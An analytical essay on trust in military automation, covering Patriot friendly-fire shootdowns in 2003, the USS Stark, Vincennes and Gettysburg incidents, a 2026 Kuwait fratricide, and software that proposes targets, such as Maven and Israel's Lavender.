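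The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March. As it began to descend, its flight path matched a Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

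Many things had gone wrong before that minute. The Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because the programmers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit, so its crew did not know to follow the procedures for an aircraft without IFF. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.

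The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a power failure on the Tornado might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

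The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But by waiting, the crew would have risked their own lives on the computer being wrong, and their training had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

The American investigation gave a simpler account. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, US Central Command (CENTCOM) attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing rules and procedures. The British list of causes is more useful because it explains why a single transponder failure was enough to cause two deaths.

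### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready. This was intended to give people a chance to check again before firing. Two days after the loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

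On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile to their command centre. There was no missile. Ding explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks", false paths that looked like those of ballistic missiles. The second battery's report probably did little to confirm the first, because interference between the radars could have misled both.

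Hawley writes that the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare to fire, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's aircraft instead. The crew may never have known an aircraft was there. If this account is right, the precaution introduced after the first accident helped to cause the second, because an order meant to prepare the launchers made the system fire.

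CENTCOM's summary of its investigation suggests instead that the command centre meant to fire. As quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it describes staff who "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and ordered the battery to launch status for that purpose. The difference matters because a better label on a switch might prevent a misunderstood order, but would not stop people from deliberately firing at a ghost track. The summary does not explain why the batteries had reported a missile.

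The investigators also disagreed about who was to blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight. CENTCOM took more than 20 months to release its report and decided against disciplinary action, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

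### Why rare mistakes still killed

Patriot made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 percent, destroyed a friendly aircraft. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent, by including the F-16 that fired on a Patriot. The system looks very unreliable by either figure, but it posed little risk to a pilot on any one flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down an aircraft on two of them, or one in 20,500.

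These figures are compatible because there were so few real targets. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. The same scarcity of real targets causes the false-alarm problem that Parasuraman and Riley described, but with Patriot a false alarm could launch a missile. If Patriot had fired on one in every thousand friendly flights, it would have shot at 41 friendly aircraft in a month while stopping nine missiles.

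The system had to be more reliable than an error rate of one flight in a thousand suggests. There were about 60 batteries, and several could track the same aircraft. If every battery had tracked every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to make a mistake. The real number is unknown, but the board estimated that possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so at an error rate of one in a million, the system could still be expected to kill someone. The computer's labels were almost certainly wrong more often than that. Ding reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots were afraid to fly near them.

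The board concluded that largely automatic operation was poorly suited to this war but would be needed against heavy missile attacks. In those attacks, more of the tracks are real missiles and each second of delay is more dangerous. Hawley agrees, and warns that crews who trust the automation too little and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed. The right amount of trust therefore depends on what is in the sky, even when the software stays the same.

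### What the restrictions may have cost

After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically authorised it. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get that authorisation, so Hawley judges that the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

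The order probably caused no deaths in that war, because no more ballistic missiles came, but nobody could have been sure at the time that none would. A missile as deadly as the Dhahran Scud would have killed more than nine times as many people as the two friendly-fire incidents did. The order therefore carried a risk, but this comparison doesn't show that it was wrong, because most missiles do not hit a full barracks and the restriction also protected thousands of later flights.

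A narrower order would have been hard to design. Forbidding crews to fire at supposed anti-radiation missiles would have saved the Tornado and left the defence against ballistic missiles intact. It would not have saved the F/A-18, which was shot down because of a false ballistic missile track. Preventing that loss required confirmation from a different kind of sensor or from another air-defence system. The Defense Science Board found that the necessary communication links and ability to match tracks between systems did not exist.

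### Hawley's explanation and Ding's

Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the incidents. Major General Michael Vane, then chief of air defence artillery, had asked for it because he was worried about what he called a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. By Hawley's account, the Army believed after 1991 that Patriot's automatic mode worked, and taught crews to rely on it without question. It then cut their training and put less experienced people at the controls. Training consisted largely of rote drills, which left crews unprepared for anything unusual.

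He also thinks the job suits people badly. Someone who watches a reliable machine for hours gradually loses track of the situation, and then has to understand it within a minute when something goes wrong. A person at the console therefore provides little control in practice. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Navy operates its comparable Aegis system differently, and CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the two in a case study.

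Hawley had warned about most of this in an unpublished 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley himself reports this praise for his work, but the British inquiry independently found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system and had prepared them poorly for false alarms.

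Ding, a political scientist, argues that the main causes came earlier, in how the Army bought the software and how the contractor, Raytheon, developed it. The Army and Raytheon used a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements first and developers then design, build and test the software. The soldiers who will use it have little say until the end, when major changes are too expensive. In Ding's theory, this leads to accidents in three ways: developers build confusing controls, fail to foresee how soldiers will use the system, and leave known faults uncorrected. Dhahran is an example of the second, since the developers did not expect anyone to run a battery for 100 hours.

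The best evidence for the theory in the 2003 case is how much people already knew about the system's problems. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or added it to crew training. Encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly repaired it. In February 2004, ten months before CENTCOM published its summary, Riggs (2004) asked in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, whether chronic problems with Patriot had contributed to White's death.

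The two explanations overlap a good deal. Hawley also criticises the waterfall process, and Ding relies on Hawley for much of the evidence about Patriot. They differ most over whether better crews would have helped. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had very little time and information to decide whether to overrule the computer.

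The details of the two incidents count against that. The British inquiry thought a short delay in firing would probably have saved the Tornado. And if Hawley is right about the order to bring launchers to ready, a tactical director who remembered which mode the batteries were in would not have given it. Ding's argument is stronger as a guide to prevention. Better training has to work for every crew on every shift, whereas narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile would have protected the Tornado whoever was on duty. At Dhahran, where the crew had no sign of a fault, training could hardly have helped.

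Neither account explains the Tornado's faulty IFF or the battery's missing communications equipment, since neither Patriot's software nor its crew's trust in it caused them. Ding also acknowledges that ghost tracks fit a rival theory, that some unforeseeable accidents are inevitable in complex systems. His evidence that a different process makes software safer comes from a flight-planning tool that worked well during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, but that tool did not have to tell friends from enemies.

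After 2003, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added more checks before firing, and taught trainees to question the computer's labels. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. The Defense Science Board's main remedy was to give operators more control, which can achieve little if they are not proficient.

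### The F-15s over Kuwait

A more recent case shows how easily people can blame automation too soon. On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", and there were rumours that a missile system on the ground was responsible, which was easy to believe for anyone who remembered 2003.

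Within days, other reports suggested that a fighter pilot had shot down the F-15s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* attributed the suspicion to people familiar with the matter. An article on the defence news site TWZ (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. TWZ could not confirm this but noted that the crews' survival and the visible damage to one jet suggested small air-to-air missiles. In June, *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* (Naylor, 2026) still attributed all three losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Later that month, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reported that Iranian pilots had said on state television that their own raid caused the confusion,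 a claim Iran had an obvious interest in making.

No official finding has yet been made public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, cites only CENTCOM's statement of 2 March for these losses. That statement does not contradict the later reports, since a country's air defences can include its fighters.

If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, that pilot shot down as many friendly jets in one morning as Patriot and its crews endangered in the whole 2003 war, counting the F-16 in that war. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that on 4 December 2026 the US lost an F-16 there to what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Requiring a person to decide therefore does not rule out friendly fire. Determining whether people make this mistake more or less often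 than Patriot does would take error rates for both in similarly crowded skies.

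## Three warships: a defence left off, a display misread, a fault unseen

Warships carry automated air defences that work much like Patriot, and their crews can also fire too late or at the wrong aircraft. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark did not fire at the two missiles that hit it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. The official investigations only partly support reading the Stark as a case of too little trust in a machine and the two cruisers as cases of too much.

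### USS Stark and the Phalanx gun

On the night of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the Stark, which was patrolling the Persian Gulf. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and the attack was a mistake. The Stark never fired a weapon, and both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors.

The Stark's last defence was Phalanx, a multi-barrelled gun with its own radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* reported that it fired 3,000 rounds a minute and had a range of about one mile. An Exocet flies at about 600 miles per hour, so it covers that mile in six seconds. Hardly any crew could recognise a missile, decide and fire in that time, so Phalanx has an automatic mode that fires without an order at anything that meets its criteria for a threat. In manual mode it tracks objects but waits for an operator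 to fire. On stand-by it has power but is not ready to fire.

Three days after the attack, the Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters why the ship's Phalanx gun had not fired. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said the crew normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. They were switching it to automatic, he said, when the first missile hit. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1987) thought Brindel would have been derelict to leave it on automatic with so many friendly aircraft in the area.

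Later events showed the fear was reasonable. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Several rounds hit the Missouri. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing the practice target.

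The formal investigation into the attack on the Stark, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released in censored form, found that Phalanx was on stand-by throughout the attack. Fear of hitting a friend doesn't explain why nobody had put it even in manual mode. Its operator had left the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, about 20 minutes earlier to go to the toilet, and had not come back. Brindel had told reporters that he was in that room, but the investigators found that he was in his cabin.

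In manual mode the gun could not have fired without an operator, which would have addressed the worry about shooting down friendly aircraft. Manual mode might also have warned the crew. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said Phalanx "should have provided alarms" in that mode. A crew worried only about hitting friendly aircraft therefore had good reason to keep the gun in manual with someone at the console.

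The crew also had reason to distrust the gun. It had been intermittently failing one of its self-tests because of what turned out to be a badly connected wire. Brindel knew about the fault but did not report the gun as defective, because his combat systems officer had told him it would still work in an emergency setting. The crew had not test-fired it since 22 March, partly because some of them wrongly believed they had to be in an approved gunnery area to do so. They would probably have reported the gun if they had given up on it, so if anything they trusted it more than its condition justified.

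The best explanation is that the crew did not think anyone was attacking them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraq had flown 330 missions of this kind in the previous nine months, and neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship. The tactical action officer, who was running the ship's defence in the captain's absence, assumed that this jet would also fly past. At 9.03 p.m. a radar operator asked to send it the standard radio warning, and the officer replied, "No, wait." At 9.05 the jet turned towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles (60 kilometres) away, but nobody noticed for about two minutes, and by then the pilot was firing the first missile. The crew radioed the jet and armed the chaff launchers at 9.08, and the missile hit at 9.09.

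Nearly all the ship's defences were unready, not just the automated one. Nobody was at the weapons control console, and the crew locked a fire-control radar on to the jet only in the last minute. A shared belief that the jet was harmless can explain this, but distrust of Phalanx can't. Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had treated a similar approach as a possible attack. When the jet was 39 miles away, they asked it to identify itself. They also turned the ship so that its weapons could fire at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The jet never turned towards them, and they did not need to fire.

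One piece of equipment on the Stark does fit the pattern of disuse. An operator had turned off the audible alarm on the receiver that detects missile radars, because it went off too easily. F-16 pilots had turned off their ground warnings for much the same reason. It is unclear whether turning off the Stark's alarm led to deaths, because the receiver's software may not have recognised the Exocet.

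Leaving Phalanx on stand-by gave up a chance to save the ship, but it is unclear how large that chance was. The investigators concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Brindel replied in a letter that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised", according to the paper's *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. The missiles also came in near the edge of the gun's field of fire, and the ship had not turned to give it a clear shot.

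### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner

After the attack on the Stark, the American military revised its rules for ships in the Gulf to stress that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. On 3 July 1988, less than fourteen months after the attack, the Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) lists the Stark among the reasons for the captain's decision to fire.

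The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system linking a powerful radar to computers that track many aircraft at once, display them and control the ship's missiles. Aegis also recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew reported after the engagement.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, as well as a Mode III code |
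| Altitude around missile launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Vertical movement | Climbing throughout | Descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |

Mode II is a military form of IFF, and American intelligence associated code 1100 with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner sent only Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use.

The crew had only the flight's seven minutes to sort this out, and the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats throughout. They also suspected the airliner from the start, because local American guidance was to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

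The false Mode II reading came from a device that the identification supervisor used to send IFF queries. It accepted replies only from a certain region, or range gate, which the supervisor had to move by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield, and left the gate there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on towards the ship. Investigators thought that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply, and that atmospheric conditions had carried the signal unusually far. The supervisor announced a possible F-14. Aegis's main computers, which matched each reply to a particular track, never held a Mode II code for the airliner.

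The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Shortly before the captain decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting over the internal circuit that the aircraft was losing height. General George Crist, the head of CENTCOM, concluded that the coordinator could not have been reading the figures on the console, which showed a steady climb. He attributed the reports to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already believe. The coordinator was sure the aircraft was an attacking F-14, and an attacker would be expected to dive.

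Meanwhile, other crew members were reading out the correct altitudes in their radio warnings to the aircraft, first 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

A reused track number may have added to the confusion. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then changed the number to 4131, which the frigate USS Sides had given it. About three minutes later, a British warship assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. That aircraft's speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the Vincennes later reported for the airliner. This may be a coincidence. The investigators could not reconcile the reported descent with the data.

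### How the displays hid the climb

Senior officers on the Vincennes followed the battle on four large screens, which showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, along with a short label that an operator could type in. The screens could not show altitude in real time. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to compare successive figures on a small console readout. One operator had labelled the airliner "F-14" on a large screen, so everyone could see the crew's mistake there, but they had to check a console to find the evidence against it.

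Few people looked for them. The captain, Will Rogers, kept his own screen on the gunboats and relied on an officer beside him for the air picture. That officer had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it before passing on the report that the aircraft was descending. "I had no reason to doubt them," he later said of the sailors who had made the report. Another officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

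One sailor on the Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, thought the aircraft was carrying Muslim pilgrims, and another remembered people shouting that it was a commercial aircraft. The Sides was not in the gun battle, which suggests that pressure and expectation misled the Vincennes's crew more than a lack of data did.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that Aegis had performed as designed but wanted the design changed. He asked the Navy to consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to give captains some way to separate vital information from the rest.

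### Was the Vincennes a case of over-trust?

The shootdown involved too much trust in a machine, as is often said, but also too little. The false identification began with a single IFF reply, which the crew gave far more weight than it deserved. They also made too little use of the equipment that was right. The U.S. Department of Defense's investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis for his information. This is a failure of what Lee and See call specificity, since the crew should have relied heavily on the radar's altitude and given little weight to one stray IFF reply.

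CSET's comparison of Patriot and Aegis treats the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation. That is closer to the truth, but there is little sign that anyone on board saw the correct altitude and rejected it because it came from a computer; mostly they trusted one another and did not look. CSET also goes too far in writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and a military jet could have sent a Mode III code to disguise itself.

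Crowe and Crist disagreed about whether the false reports changed the outcome. Crowe thought the crew would probably have treated the aircraft the same way without the F-14 label, because it was unidentified, flying straight at the ship and not answering warnings. He also doubted the altitude alone would have been decisive. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

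Rogers's own conduct supports Crist's view. He had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he held back because the ship had detected no signals from an attacker's radar. He fired only after hearing that the aircraft was descending. He might well have waited longer if someone had told him that it was climbing through 12,000 feet.

### USS Gettysburg and the failing IFF

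In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the carrier's group. The Gettysburg's crew mistook an F/A-18 returning to the carrier for a cruise missile and shot it down. Both people on board ejected in time. About a minute later, a second missile from the cruiser headed for another returning F/A-18. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea.

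The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the findings at length. The ship's IFF had several intermittent faults. It sometimes displayed out-of-date replies and sometimes failed to show replies in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before they fired. A radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but its radar was having problems too.

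Several crew members told investigators that the IFF often failed. But nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command, so the people on watch that night did not know it was down.

Invented figures show why this mattered. Suppose that when the equipment works, a friendly jet fails to answer one query in 100, and a cruise missile never answers. No reply is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the ship's equipment is down, it shows no reply from either, so silence can't help the crew tell them apart. If the equipment works half the time, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will treat silence as much stronger evidence than it is.

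The watch therefore over-trusted the IFF, much as the crew at Dhahran over-trusted their Patriot. Some of the people who understood the IFF fault were aboard the Gettysburg, whereas those who understood the Patriot's fault were thousands of miles from Dhahran. With a simple status check at the start of each watch, the crew could have known to give less weight to a missing reply.

Faulty equipment was only one of the causes. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group but had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. The ship had returned to the Red Sea three days before the shootdown and had taken no part in planning that night's strike on the Houthis, so its crew had less chance to learn when and where to expect friendly jets. There was confusion aboard about what the ship was shooting at, and the crew either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

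### Two captains, two standards

The Navy's investigators held the Gettysburg's captain responsible. They acknowledged that some of the earlier decisions that limited his options were beyond his control, but found his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". They judged it against "the totality of information" available to him, including information his crew had failed to bring him. The Navy replaced him a little more than a month later.

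Rogers had been held to a more lenient standard. Crowe concluded that, given what Rogers believed at the time, he had no other prudent or responsible course, and the Pentagon cleared him. The Navy blamed the captain of the Gettysburg, whose equipment had failed. By that standard, Rogers would have been in a weaker position, because consoles in the room where he sat showed the correct altitude.

The circumstances explain part of the difference. Rogers faced an unidentified aircraft coming from Iran, whereas the Gettysburg fired at jets landing on the carrier it was protecting. The stricter standard is also useful because it gives captains a reason to find out before a battle which equipment is unreliable. It would be unfair only if a captain had no realistic way to learn of the fault, and the investigators found that the Gettysburg's captain could have understood and reduced the problem.

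### Repairs across the fleet

A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had found the IFF problem "across the board", not just on the Gettysburg. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had begun 15 changes to combat training.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the public summary of the investigation, mentions neither the IFF nor Link 16. It attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, cohesion in the group and "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not step in firmly enough to correct one another. Anyone who read only the summary would conclude that the remedy was a better crew, even though other ships had the same IFF problem and a well-drilled crew might not have known about it either.

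### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

CSET published its comparison of Aegis and Patriot in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired. According to CSET, the two systems have much the same automatic modes, but the Navy and the Army use them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft, even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and its training stresses that the crew is responsible for the result.

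CSET's study presents the Navy more favourably than the Army, though it cites the Vincennes as proof that the Navy's approach isn't safe. In its account, the Army taught its crews to trust a machine without question, while the Navy taught its crews to be sceptical. One lesson CSET draws is that organisations can reduce automation bias.

The Gettysburg case weakens that favourable view. Having several people check each identification is supposed to catch errors, but the Navy found this "forceful backup" lacking. Extra people also add little protection if they all depend on the same source. Four people on the Vincennes believed the airliner was descending, and Crowe noted that they may not have reached that belief independently. On the Gettysburg, a dozen sailors looking at the same faulty IFF display would not have provided independent checks.

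The evidence for the Navy's scepticism about IFF is also weaker than it looks. CSET quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that warns crews that the equipment may not be working properly and advises them to get as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that doesn't reply. But if time is short, the manual continues, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A ship under missile attack is nearly always short of time, so in practice a crew following the manual would usually have to treat a missing reply as hostile, even if they doubted the equipment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also acted on a missing IFF reply, despite the Army's very different approach.

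This evidence does not show that the Navy's practice is worse than the Army's. More than 30 American warships had taken part in sustained combat operations by late 2025, and one shootdown and one near miss do not give an error rate that can be compared with Patriot's.

A fair comparison would also count the attacks that crews failed to stop. CSET mentions the Stark only as background to the Vincennes, but the Stark shows the danger of leaving decisions to people. Every defence on the ship depended on somebody recognising the attack, and nobody did until the first missile was about to be launched or already in flight. Phalanx in automatic mode would not have depended on anyone believing that an Iraqi pilot could attack an American ship, though it might have missed, or on another day might have fired at a friendly aircraft.

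## Targets proposed by software in Gaza and Iran

An air-defence crew has seconds or minutes to judge something flying towards it. An army that plans to bomb a house or a headquarters usually has longer, so a person can check the target first. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used software to propose targets faster than people could find them unaided. Both militaries have answered critics by saying that people make the final decision. Neither has published its records, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous officers and officials.

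### From surveillance data to a strike

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is one such decision-support system and the US military's main targeting software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. The system first combines data on one map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. In the Iran war, the sources included radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

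Machine-learning programs then search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. Once an operator selects a target, another program ranks the aircraft or missile units that could attack it, comparing factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator can order the attack in the same program and watch the result.

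A person therefore has at least two decisions to make: whether the label is right and whether to attack. Officers can also take targets from militaries' lists of buildings that analysts identified years earlier, without starting from a yellow box.

Software that lists people gives each person a score for how closely their data resemble those of known members of an armed group. Someone chooses a cut-off, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list.

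Such systems can contribute to a wrongful attack in three ways. The data may be wrong, as when a database lists a school as a barracks. The software may draw a wrong inference from correct data, as when it marks a man as a militant because he bought a militant's old phone. And the person in charge may approve a proposal without checking anything that could show it is wrong, which lets the other two errors through.

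The software is meant to save labour. In exercises in 2023–24, a US Army corps using Maven matched the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before it, or about one target every 86 seconds. At that rate, 20 people working around the clock could give each target 29 minutes of one person's time, whereas 2,000 people could give it 48 hours. Planners had chosen many of the Iranian targets in advance, so the real time for review may have been much longer, and the number of reviewers is not public. Even so, the calculation shows that some of the labour saved can be the work of checking targets.

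### Lavender

The best-known system for listing people as targets is Israel's Lavender. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a machine-learning program that held data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated nearly all of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Its developers had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then looked for people with similar features, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses.

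The officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks in, intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90 percent belonged to the armed groups. The army then gave officers general approval to use the lists, without requiring them to find out why the program had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

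One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the program's decisions. The officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

Two other systems worked alongside Lavender. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* explains that Habsora proposed buildings as targets, while Where's Daddy? alerted the military when someone on Lavender's list had gone home, often to their family. Abraham's sources said the army preferred to attack junior militants at home because it was easier, and that it accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each of them. Sometimes the army bombed a home after the target had left, because nobody had checked again that the target was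 there.

The program's advocates had thought that human judgment slowed the process. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, argued for a machine that would generate thousands of targets. According to Abraham, the book described people as a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets.

In reply to the reports, the Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

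The statement about the rules may well be true, since the officers were describing what people did in practice. The statement that no system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept, because Abraham quotes a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that started from some known members of a group and found the rest. The lecturer also said people made the final decisions.

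In December 2024 the New York Times, using military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. This supports what Abraham's sources said about civilian deaths, but it doesn't confirm Lavender's error rate or the 20-second checks, which still depend on anonymous testimony. No outside investigator has examined the program.

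### What a 10 percent error rate means

If a tenth of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, it included 3,700 people who were not militants. Nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked, so this figure does not show how many died.

The estimate is also less certain than it looks. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, sampling error alone would allow a true rate of about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The rate would also change with the cut-off, which Abraham's sources said the army did move. In an invented example, a strict cut-off produces a list of 20,000 names, 5 percent of them wrong, and a looser one produces 37,000 names, 10 percent of them wrong. The looser cut-off adds 17,000 names, of which 2,700, or 16 percent, are wrong. An officer who has heard that the program is "90 percent accurate" would trust those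 additional names too much.

Lavender would have wrongly marked only about one in 600 Gazans who were not militants. As with Patriot in 2003, real targets were so rare that even a low error rate produced many mistakes.

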